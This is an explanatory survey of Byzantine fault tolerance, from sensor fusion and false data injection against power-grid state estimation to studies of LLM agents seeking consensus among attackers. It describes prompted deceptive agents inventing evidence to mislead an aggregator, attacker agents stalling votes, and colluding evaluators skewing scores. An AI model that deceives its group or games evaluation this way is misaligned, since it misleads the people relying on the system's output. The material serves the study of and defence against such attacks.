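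A control program that receives an interval has to decide what to do when only part of the interval is dangerous. In Marzullo's example, the program controls a chemical reaction vessel. It should open the relief valve if any point in the pressure interval is above the maximum. If it may add a catalyst only above some minimum pressure, it should wait until every point in the interval is above that minimum. Both rules err on the side of safety, so the program may sometimes open the valve unnecessarily or add the catalyst late.

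Marzullo asks designers to build the intervals from sensors that fail independently. Identical sensors may not, since ice can block several of them on an aircraft at once. If sensors fail briefly and recover, the limit f must be at least the number of sensors that were faulty at any point while the program was collecting its readings.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a theorem prover to check that Marzullo's result always contains the true value. But Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because Marzullo's result can jump when a reading barely changes. If [30, 31] in the example above were [22.5, 31] instead, the point 22.5 would lie in three intervals, and the result would become [21.5, 22.5]. If the lower end then moved from 22.5 to 22.51, the result would shrink back to [21.5, 22]. Schmid and Schossmaier's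 method avoids this by returning the interval from the (f + 1)th highest lower end to the (f + 1)th lowest upper end, which is [21.5, 22.5] in all three cases.

### Agreeing to within a small error

In both Wagner's and Marzullo's methods, a single program combines the readings. If several nodes combine them separately, a faulty sensor can send each node a different interval, and their results will differ. In 1996 Brooks and Iyengar published an algorithm for this case. Every node sends its interval to all the others. Each node then finds every stretch where at least n − f intervals overlap, takes the midpoint of each stretch, and averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of overlapping intervals. The algorithm outputs a single best estimate as well as a range.

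Suppose the faulty fourth sensor sends [30, 31] to one node and [21.8, 24] to another. Marzullo's method gives the first node [21.5, 22] and the second [21.5, 22.5], so their upper limits are 0.5 apart. With Brooks and Iyengar's weights, the first node's estimate is 21.75 and the second's is 21.93, a difference of 0.18. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) compares fusion methods by this kind of disagreement and derives bounds on how much of it faulty inputs can cause.

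A single exchange leaves some disagreement, but further rounds can make it as small as the designer likes. Approximate agreement, which Dolev and colleagues introduced in 1986, requires all honest nodes to end within a chosen distance ε of each other, with final values inside the range of the honest starting values. In each round, every node sends its value to all the others, discards the f highest and f lowest values it has, and averages a selection of the rest.

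In an example with four nodes and f = 1, the honest nodes A, B and C start at 20, 21 and 23. The faulty node D sends 0 to A and C, and 100 to B.

| Round | A | B | C | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 21 | 23 | 3 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 22 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 21.25 | 20.5 | 0.75 |

In round 1, A has the values 0, 20, 21 and 23, discards 0 and 23, and averages the other two to get 20.5. B has 20, 21, 23 and 100, discards 20 and 100, and gets 22. The gap halves in every round, so it falls below 0.01 after nine rounds.

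Approximate agreement needs the same 3f + 1 nodes as exact agreement without signatures. With only three nodes, trimming one value at each end leaves just the median, which failed to bring the aircraft processors into agreement. When f is large, approximate agreement takes far fewer messages than the recursive protocol for exact agreement, because nodes never relay each other's values. Dolev and colleagues also gave a version for asynchronous networks, where deterministic protocols for exact agreement do not work.

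### Nodes that reach only their neighbours

In most sensor networks, a node can't reach every other node directly. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule for nodes that exchange values only with their neighbours and have no map of the network. The rule is called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. In each round, a node takes these steps:

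1. It collects its neighbours' current values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the values lower than its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

An honest node never discards its own value, since that value did not come from a faulty node. The limit f here applies to each neighbourhood, so a large network can contain many more than f faulty nodes, provided no honest node has more than f of them as neighbours. Under this condition, the honest nodes' values always stay within the range in which they started, however the network is connected.

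Whether the values also converge depends on the pattern of links. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to two nodes in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 20, the other starts at 30, and f = 2. Each node receives two values that differ from its own and discards both, so no node ever changes its value, even if none is faulty or hijacked. Yet this network is well connected in the usual sense, since splitting it in two requires removing five nodes.

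LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR brings the honest nodes to a common value if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside it. If the nodes disagree, those with the highest values and those with the lowest form two such groups, so some member of one group has at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside it. At most f of these neighbours are faulty, so at least f + 1 are honest. The node discards at most f values on their side of its own, so it keeps at least one honest value, which pulls its own value away from its group's.

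With f = 1, the network has to be 3-robust. A complete network of five nodes meets this condition because the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most two members, so each of its members has at least three neighbours outside the group.

Removing two links that have no node in common leaves a wheel, with a hub H linked to all four nodes of a ring A–B–C–D. If the ring is split into the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, each ring node has only two neighbours outside its group. For A, these are D and H. The wheel is therefore not 3-robust, and a faulty hub can keep the groups from agreeing. Suppose A and B start at 20, C and D start at 30, and H sends 20 to A and B but 30 to C and D. A receives 20 from B, 20 from H and 30 from D, so it discards the 30 and stays at 20. C receives 30 from D, 30 from H and 20 from B, so it discards the 20 and stays at 30. By symmetry, B stays at 20 and D at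 30, so the two groups never agree.

The wheel does meet the classical conditions for agreement with one faulty node, since it has at least four nodes and at least three must be removed to disconnect it. A protocol in which nodes relay messages along several paths would therefore succeed where W-MSR fails. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes W-MSR's stricter requirement as a trade-off for using an algorithm that needs little computation.

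The faulty hub also depended on equivocation, which means sending different values to different neighbours. If it had to broadcast one value to all of them, as nodes often do by radio, and it sent 20, C would receive 20 from both B and H. C could discard only one of them, so it would start to move. LeBlanc and colleagues give an exact condition for a network with at most f faulty nodes that can't equivocate, and the wheel meets it for f = 1.

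Checking a large network for robustness is hard because the number of pairs of groups grows exponentially with the number of nodes. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method that works for all networks is known. Designers can avoid the check by growing the network from a small robust one. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new node is linked to at least r existing ones. For example, a designer who starts with five fully linked nodes and gives each new node three links can build a 3-robust network of 100 nodes with 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every node were linked to every other.

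W-MSR keeps the final value within the range of the honest nodes' starting values, but an attacker can still choose where in that range it falls. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes in which the most connected node was malicious. It pulled the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1 under ordinary averaging, but not under W-MSR. The researchers note that it could still have brought the group to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the honest readings are close together.

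### Attackers who know the system

All the methods so far compare readings of the same quantity. The meters in a power grid measure different quantities, such as the power flowing through different lines, but the laws of physics relate these quantities to each other. A control centre uses these relationships to estimate the grid's state and to check the meters against each other.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show how an attacker can defeat this check. In the simplified linear model that they use, the readings are

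z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state, and e is the measurement error. The matrix H states how each reading depends on each part of the state. It follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre computes the state that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W is a matrix that gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If its length exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

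This test works well against a single broken meter. Suppose the state is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. They should read 5, 3 and 2. If the first meter wrongly reads 6, no state fits all three readings, because 6 − 3 is not 2. The best fit, with equal weights, is about x₁ = 5.67 and x₂ = 3.33, which differs from each reading by about 0.33.

An attacker who knows H can choose any shift c in the state and add a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then becomes

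(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c, but the residual does not change. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, at any threshold and for any size of shift. In the small example, a shift of c = (1, 0) adds 1 to the first and third meter readings. The three meters now read 6, 3 and 3, which fit a state of (6, 3) perfectly.

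The attacker only has to change the meters that the shift affects. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids. In the largest, with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, 10 compromised meters were usually enough to shift one chosen part of the state by any chosen amount. That is less than 1% of the meters, far below the median's limit of one half. The median's limit is higher because all the thermometers measure the same temperature, whereas only a few meters in a grid depend on any one part of its state.

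The attack is hard to carry out in practice because grid operators don't usually publish H, and the attacker has to change several readings consistently before the control centre processes them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) discuss such constraints in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, but they also describe stronger attacks that hide part of the false data within the measurement errors that operators normally tolerate.

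The algebra also suggests a defence, which is to protect a set of meters whose readings are enough to determine the whole state. Every possible shift then changes at least one protected reading, so the attack can't stay hidden. In the small example, protecting the first two meters is enough.

### Recovering the true state

Detecting an attack is easier than undoing it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask when an operator can compute the exact state of a system even though an attacker controls up to f of its n sensors. The system changes over time by a known rule, and the operator collects readings over T time steps:

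x(t + 1) = Ax(t)  
y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes, C describes what the sensors measure, and e(t) contains the attacker's changes, which can be of any size. The model has no ordinary measurement noise, so the entries of e(t) are zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if hijacking another one takes much longer than collecting the readings.

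Let d be any nonzero difference between two possible starting states. Over the T steps, this difference changes the readings of some sensors and leaves others as they were. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the operator can recover the state exactly when every such d changes the readings of more than 2f sensors. In symbols, with "supp" for the set of sensors whose entry is not zero, the condition is

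|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹d)| > 2f for every d ≠ 0

where the exponent in the last term is the number of steps minus one.

Every shift d in the state must change the readings of more than 2f sensors. Suppose some d changes only 2f. An attacker can hijack f of them and make them report what they would if the state had shifted by d. Then f sensors fit the true state, f fit the shifted one, and the rest give the same readings in both cases. Each state would explain the readings with exactly f hijacked sensors, so the operator can't tell which is true. Conversely, if two different states can each explain the readings with at most f hijacked sensors, the difference between them changes at most 2f sensors, so requiring more than 2f is enough to rule this out. No shift can change more than all n sensors, so 2f must be less than n, which means that fewer than half of the sensors may be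 compromised, however long the operator watches.

A system can fail even when fewer than half of its sensors are hijacked. Suppose two insulated rooms have three thermometers each. Two hijacked thermometers are only a third of the total, but if both are in the same room, they outnumber the working one there. To tolerate a given number of hijacked sensors, a system needs each temperature change to affect more than twice that many sensors. A change in one room affects only three, so this system tolerates one hijacked sensor. If heat flows between the rooms in a known way, a change in one room eventually affects the readings in the other. All six sensors then help determine both temperatures, and the system tolerates two hijacked sensors.

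The same condition applies to Liu and colleagues' test grid. Some shifts of its state affect only 10 of the 1,122 meters, so from a single set of readings, an operator can be sure of recovering the state only if the attacker controls four meters or fewer. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate the maximum share of hijacked sensors, just under half, after enough time steps. "Almost all" here means that if someone picked the numbers in A and C at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exception would be zero. But in real systems, many of these numbers are exactly zero because one part doesn't affect another, as in the insulated rooms, so engineers need to check each system individually.

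Even when recovery is possible in principle, it may take too much computation. The best method is to find the state that explains the readings with the fewest hijacked sensors. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have one. Computers can do this quickly, but it can fail under some attacks that the best method would survive. When all the sensors measure one constant quantity, it gives the median, which is 22 for the five thermometers at the start.

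### When the outlier is right

Each of these methods needs a numerical scale or a physical model. When Anand and Pappas apply a trimming filter to LLM agents, for example, they have the agents propose integers. Interval fusion needs a correct margin of error for each honest sensor. The recovery method of Fawzi and colleagues needs accurate values for A and C, because an operator with the wrong model may blame an honest sensor for the model's error.

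These rules also need enough honest sensors measuring the same or related things. On Lake Fulmor, the shared fault in a type of converter board affected four of nine buoys. A median of nine readings can tolerate at most four bad ones, so a fifth could have put the result outside the honest range. In the Intel laboratory, where all the batteries ran down together, no such rule could have guaranteed a good result.

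Accurate sensors in different places can also disagree because conditions differ. Suppose the five thermometers are in different rooms, and the one that reads 100 degrees is in a room that is on fire. The trimmed mean is still 22, which is a fair estimate of the temperature in the other rooms. But a fire alarm that used it would stay silent, because trimming discards the reading from the burning room.

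## Can LLM agents agree on a number, and do classical filters help?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers asked groups of LLM agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No number was better than any other, so the agents only had to agree. A short program can do this easily. Agents guided only by a prompt often failed, but they did much better when a program trimmed the set of numbers they received.

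### The number game

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a random starting number. The game then ran for up to 50 rounds, each with these steps:

1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification.
2. Every agent looks at the proposals and votes to stop or continue.
3. The game ends if at least two-thirds of all agents, including any attackers, vote to stop.

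The game ended in "valid consensus" if, when the agents stopped, all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. If the agents stopped in any other state, the outcome was invalid. If they never stopped, the game timed out.

The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 games without attackers, 41.6% reached valid consensus, with a rate of 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

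These are poor results for such an easy task. Every message reached every agent, so without attackers, the agents could have agreed every time by adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In games without attackers, the larger model succeeded 59.1% of the time when the prompt warned that the network might contain them. When the prompt instead told the agents that all the others were honest and added "trust them!", the model succeeded 75.4% of the time and took about half as long. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that mentioning possible attackers makes agreement harder, but the reassurance in the second prompt may account for some of the difference.

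### Why the games stalled

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents on the larger model, and ran 25 games per setting. The attackers were also LLM agents, which could propose any number and adapt to what the others did, but could not equivocate, pose as other agents or block messages. Even one attacker made the success rate collapse. Most failed games timed out and few ended with an invalid result, so the agents lost liveness but mostly kept safety.

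The voting rule explains much of this. A game could end badly only if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop too early, and the honest agents had instructions to wait until they all seemed to agree. Attackers could stall a game just by withholding their votes. With eight honest agents and three attackers, two-thirds of the 11 votes rounds up to eight, so if no attacker voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so in the same round.

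The prompt may have made honest agents more hesitant. One part defined winning as all honest agents proposing the same number, but another part required all agents to do so, which an attacker can always prevent.

The attackers' instructions also favoured stalling, because their goal was to keep the honest agents from agreeing and a timeout counted as a win. Nobody told them to steer the group toward a particular number, so the experiment provides little evidence that LLM agents can resist steering.

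The researchers counted a consensus as valid only if an honest agent had started with the chosen number. No protocol could have guaranteed this with attackers present. Suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers and all appear to follow the rules. The agent that proposed the chosen number could be the attacker, and then no honest agent started with it. Classical protocols usually guarantee less, for example that if all honest nodes start with the same value, they decide on it. The stricter condition probably explains few of the failures, since most games ended without a decision.

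### Trimming the numbers with code

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, without a vote to stop, and each agent received only the previous round's proposals. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end, whatever that number was. Some attackers proposed numbers near 50 and others proposed numbers near 0, to draw the honest agents toward different numbers.

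Under the classical requirement of 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f attackers, 15 honest agents should be able to tolerate up to seven attackers. But the agents often failed to agree when there were only two attackers, and sometimes when there were none. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help. With six attackers, all 30 runs failed, whether they lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then had a program discard the f highest and f lowest proposals before the agents received the rest. This raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The table shows the results at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Each percentage comes from ten runs.

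| Temperature | No attackers, unfiltered | Two attackers, unfiltered | Two attackers, filtered | Four attackers, unfiltered | Four attackers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In these runs, f was the exact number of attackers, which a designer rarely knows. The researchers therefore also set f to 6 and tested four, two and no attackers. The agents agreed in every run with the filter, compared with 20%, 30% and 60% of runs, respectively, without it.

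The filter helped even when there were no attackers. With 15 agents and f = 6, it discards 12 proposals, so each agent receives at most the three in the middle. All the agents then have nearly the same short list of similar numbers. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from making the task easier rather than from removing false values.

Anand and Pappas also tested a network in which some agents had no direct link. They checked every relevant way to divide it into groups and showed that a classical trimming algorithm would work with up to four attackers, but not with five. With four or fewer, the LLM agents usually agreed even without the filter, so adding it made little difference. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's many links already made it robust, but unfiltered agents often failed in a complete network, which has even more links. Having fewer neighbours may have helped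 by giving each agent fewer numbers to process, but the experiment did not test this.

### A prompt is not a protocol

The failures do not contradict the classical theorems, which establish that a correct algorithm exists when enough nodes are honest. Other ways of choosing the next number can still fail. An LLM agent instructed to "propose a value that helps reach consensus" follows a prompted policy, meaning that the model decides what to do each time, and nothing makes it carry out the steps of a proven algorithm.

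The theorems do not cover the filtered agents either. Approximate agreement also requires each node to average the trimmed values, but Anand and Pappas used code only for the trimming and let the model choose the next number. If f is at least the number of attackers, every number that reaches the model lies within the range of the honest proposals, but the model's next proposal may fall outside it. Code could also do the averaging to restore the guarantee, but the task would then no longer need a language model.

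Models do sometimes give values outside the range of those they receive. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this with eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model started with an estimate of how likely a claim was to be true, received another agent's estimate, and revised its own. An agent that averaged the two estimates would always end up between them. The models sometimes moved away from the other agent's estimate, as an agent would if it started at 40%, received 60%, and moved to 35%.

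Classical convergence proofs rely on the gap between the highest and lowest values never growing. If agents can leave the range by up to δ, the gap can grow by as much as 2δ in a round, δ at each end. A program could prevent this by clipping each agent's new number to the range of the trimmed values it received. The gap between honest agents' numbers could then never grow, but it might not shrink.

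Designers can also put part of an algorithm into the prompt. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents given only a task description with agents also given some or all of a classical algorithm in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Agents given partial pseudocode consistently did better than those given only the task description. The benefit depended on the model, as Llama agents often improved while Qwen agents changed little. These experiments used other coordination tasks, such as choosing a colour that differs from every neighbour's, so they do not show how much pseudocode would help in the number game. A model may also make mistakes in following even complete pseudocode.

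### Why larger groups can find it harder

The classical bound depends on the share of faulty nodes, so a larger network with the same share is no worse off. The falling success rate in Berdoz and colleagues' game must therefore have another cause. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a simpler game that suggests one. Each agent holds one of two equally good opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent receives a list of everyone else's opinions and picks its own again. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of picking the first opinion was close to

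P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks an opinion at random.

Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. If β = 1, the next agent has about a 60% chance of picking that opinion, so the split tends to stay the same. If β = 3, the chance is about 77%, so the majority tends to grow.

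Reaching complete agreement is harder. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite opinion with probability 1/(1 + e²ᵝ), or about 1.8% if β = 2. At that rate, a group of ten would have 0.18 dissenters on average, and a group of 1,000 would have 18. To keep the average below one, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that complete agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

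This limit may come from how models handle long lists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) found that β stopped falling for GPT-4o when the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in long lists when that was the only question. It therefore seems able to find the majority, but less reliable at using it when it also has to choose an opinion. An easy remedy is to have a program count the opinions. For two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, β did not fall even without the count.

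Larger groups don't always have more trouble agreeing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which agents meet in pairs and earn points if they both choose the same one of two words. In simulations based on the measured choices of four models, populations almost always settled on one word, and which word they chose was more predictable in larger populations. Agents remember only their last five meetings, so they never have to process a long list, and they have up to 1,000 rounds to agree.

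Agreement is harder when the answer also has to be correct. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) divided the data for a problem among up to 100 agents, all of which had to submit the right answer. The three open models tested never succeeded on the hardest problems with 50 or more agents. The agents often exchanged enough information to solve a problem but failed to combine it correctly.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

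Both number games used small models and few runs. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. With two attackers and no filter, Anand and Pappas recorded success rates between 0% and 80% in different batches of ten runs, and allowing more rounds did not steadily improve them.

The attackers also suited the filter because they proposed extreme numbers, which trimming removes. This may be why the filter kept working with more than seven attackers, beyond the classical limit. Past that limit, any algorithm can be defeated by some attack, but other attacks may still fail. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. The attackers also sent every agent the same number, whereas the classical problem is so hard because attackers can equivocate, sending different numbers to different agents.

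Stronger models do better at simple agreement without attackers. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67%. They tested larger networks only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose success rate fell to nearly zero with 100 agents on this task and on four other coordination tasks.

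Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, in a game where 36 agents had to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group chose the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree. The agents could see only their neighbours' choices. ChatGPT agents agreed in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models agreed in a combined 2 of 1,080 under the same conditions. The ChatGPT agents gave up their preferred colour more readily, and their messages included more information about their neighbours' choices.

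Their success depended heavily on the shape of the network. In two network types with many links between different areas, they agreed in 111 of 120 games. A third type consisted of nine tightly connected groups of four, with few links between the groups. There, they agreed in 18 of 30 games when they could message their neighbours, and in none of 30 when they could not. Agents that follow their neighbours can get stuck in such a network because each group may already have agreed on a different colour. The W-MSR algorithm can get stuck in a similar way.

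Jones and colleagues did not include attackers, so it is unclear whether agents that give way so readily would also give way to a malicious one. Nobody appears to have repeated either number game with the leading models of late 2026. The low success rates have therefore been shown only for small, older models, and trimming has been shown to help only with Llama-3.2-3B.

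## Does the protection survive when agents exchange text?

Consensus protocols check whether values are identical, and trimming filters sort values and discard the highest and lowest. Neither method works on ordinary text. Two honest agents who agree on why a server crashed will rarely explain it in the same words, so a program that counts identical messages will usually count their explanations as votes for different answers. A trimming filter fails because explanations can't be sorted from lowest to highest.

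Agents can avoid part of the problem by ending with a short answer, such as a number or an option letter, which a program can count. But a correct letter can come with false reasoning, and a plan or a report can't be reduced to a short answer. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to decide which messages an agent should use, based on the sender's stated confidence, scores from a panel of other agents, how similar the messages are in meaning, or the agent's own judgement.

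### One deceptive agent among six advisers

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested Mixture-of-Agents, a system that arranges language models in layers and starts with no filter. In the version they used, three models answer a question, three more receive those answers and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the new answers into one reply.

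They first used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general questions on which an automated judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4. After a correction for length, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of the comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator for six other models. The researchers then instructed one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent cancelled the whole benefit of the other five.

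The largest drop came in a multiple-choice reading test in which each adviser had only part of the passage and the aggregator had none of it. The aggregator, Mixtral 8x22B, answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without advice, 92.8% with six honest advisers, and 44.3% when one adviser in the second layer was deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's message, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points, even though that agent's part of the passage was lost too, so the false argument did far more damage than the missing information.

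This was a hard test because the aggregator could not check anything against the passage. One deceptive agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8% when every adviser had the full passage and Llama 3.1 70B was the aggregator.

### Confidence reported by the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposes CP-WBFT, a method that gives every answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the simpler version, the model generates its own confidence score. The other version uses a probe, a small statistical classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations as it writes the answer. In tests on two Llama models, the probe's estimate was correct 84% to 95% of the time.

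The group then reaches a decision in two steps:

1. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has a higher confidence than its own.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh answers 12 with a confidence of 1.0. If every agent can reach every other, all six honest agents switch to 12. A simple majority vote would have returned 35.

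### Six malicious agents out of seven

The paper reports that, despite this weakness, CP-WBFT reached 100% accuracy on a complete network in which six of the seven agents were malicious. The classical bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, allows only two faulty nodes out of seven.

But the "malicious" agents were only weaker models. In the version with stated confidence, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the six others on GPT-3.5-turbo. All seven had the same ordinary instructions to answer the question, and nobody told them to lie, collude or exaggerate their confidence. On a complete network, the seven agents averaged 70% on the maths questions before exchanging messages, so the malicious ones must have averaged at least 65%, even if the honest agent was right every time.

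The perfect scores came from the version with the probe, where the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the others on the older Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy started at 14.29%, or one in seven, as it would if the honest agent were always right and the others always wrong. The researchers had picked ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong, so the probe only had to give the right answers more confidence than the wrong ones. The probe requires access to the internals of every agent's model, and an attacker who controls an agent's computer could replace its output with 1.0.

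The experiment measured how often answers were correct, while the theorem concerns agreement among honest nodes. The theorem's bound applies to three, four or five malicious agents out of seven, where at least two honest agents have to agree. It doesn't apply to six, because agreement is trivial with only one honest agent.

Even there, good experimental results would not contradict the bound, because it covers the worst possible behaviour of the faulty nodes, and agents trying to give the right answer are far from that.

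The version with stated confidence also did badly on the paper's second task, which tested whether agents respond appropriately to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 30% on a complete network, and it fell from 17.1% to 4.3% in a star-shaped network with a weak model at the centre.

### Scores from a panel of evaluators

An obvious remedy is to have other agents judge the answers. In DecentLLMs, the system that Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents write answers and separate evaluator agents score them. This happens in four steps:

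1. Every worker sends its answer to all the evaluators.
2. Every evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic.
3. The evaluators send each other their scores, using a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the score lists, and the answer with the highest result wins.

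The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. With only one criterion, it would be the ordinary median. Using the median of the scores turns a problem about text back into a problem about numbers, which the classical tools can handle. Jo and Park assume an honest majority among both workers and evaluators, and a time limit on messages.

In one example, nine honest workers and one dishonest worker answered a question. Eight honest evaluators, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3, scored the answers. Jo and Park then added dishonest evaluators, which gave the dishonest worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system chose an honest worker's correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

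An ordinary median would have withstood this attack. In the total scores that Jo and Park list, the median with seven dishonest evaluators would be 66 for the best honest answers and 39 for the dishonest one. The geometric median is weaker here because each score list pulls the result toward itself with equal strength. The seven dishonest lists are identical and pull in the same direction, while the eight honest lists differ, so their pulls partly cancel out. Robust statistics guarantees only that a minority can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far, and on a scale that ends at 100, a limited shift can be enough to change the winner.

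The scores also have to reflect quality, and no method of combining them can ensure that. In the example, with one dishonest evaluator, the three highest-scoring answers were right, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83 points out of 100, ahead of a right answer with only 55.6. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators scored unreliably. If most honest evaluators make the same mistake, the median will be wrong too.

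On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a leader that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Jo and Park did not run these two alternatives in full. They assumed the leader would propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, which makes the alternatives look worse than they might be with a typical leader. The paper presents a design and experiments, but no proof of what is possible or impossible for LLM agents.

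### Similarity in meaning

Programs can also compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wolf and colleagues defended Mixture-of-Agents with a program that used embeddings to sort the three messages bound for the aggregator into two groups, then discarded the smaller one. This raised accuracy in the reading test from 44% to 82% and restored the full win rate on AlpacaEval.

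Three different messages always split two to one, so the program discards a message even when all three are honest. If two of the three agents sent the aggregator similar deceptive arguments, the program would probably discard the honest agent's message. Wolf and colleagues tested the defence only against a single deceptive agent.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to build a consensus protocol on embeddings. They call it Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment. In their main experiment, ten agents, of which up to two were faulty, judged whether some evidence supported a claim about the climate. Each agent gave a verdict of "support", "refute" or "insufficient", along with its reasons. The protocol works as follows:

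1. The agents exchange their texts through a broadcast protocol, so that all honest agents hold the same set.
2. Each agent groups the texts by verdict and takes the largest group. If the group has fewer than 2f + 1 members, here five, the protocol stops without a decision.
3. Each agent computes the embeddings of the texts in this group and looks for at least 2f + 1 that lie close together.
4. If it finds them, it computes their geometric median, rounds the numbers and turns them into a short digital fingerprint. The result is final when 2f + 1 agents have signed the same fingerprint.
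5. If it doesn't find them, but the verdict leads by at least one vote, the agents sign the verdict alone. Otherwise, the protocol stops.

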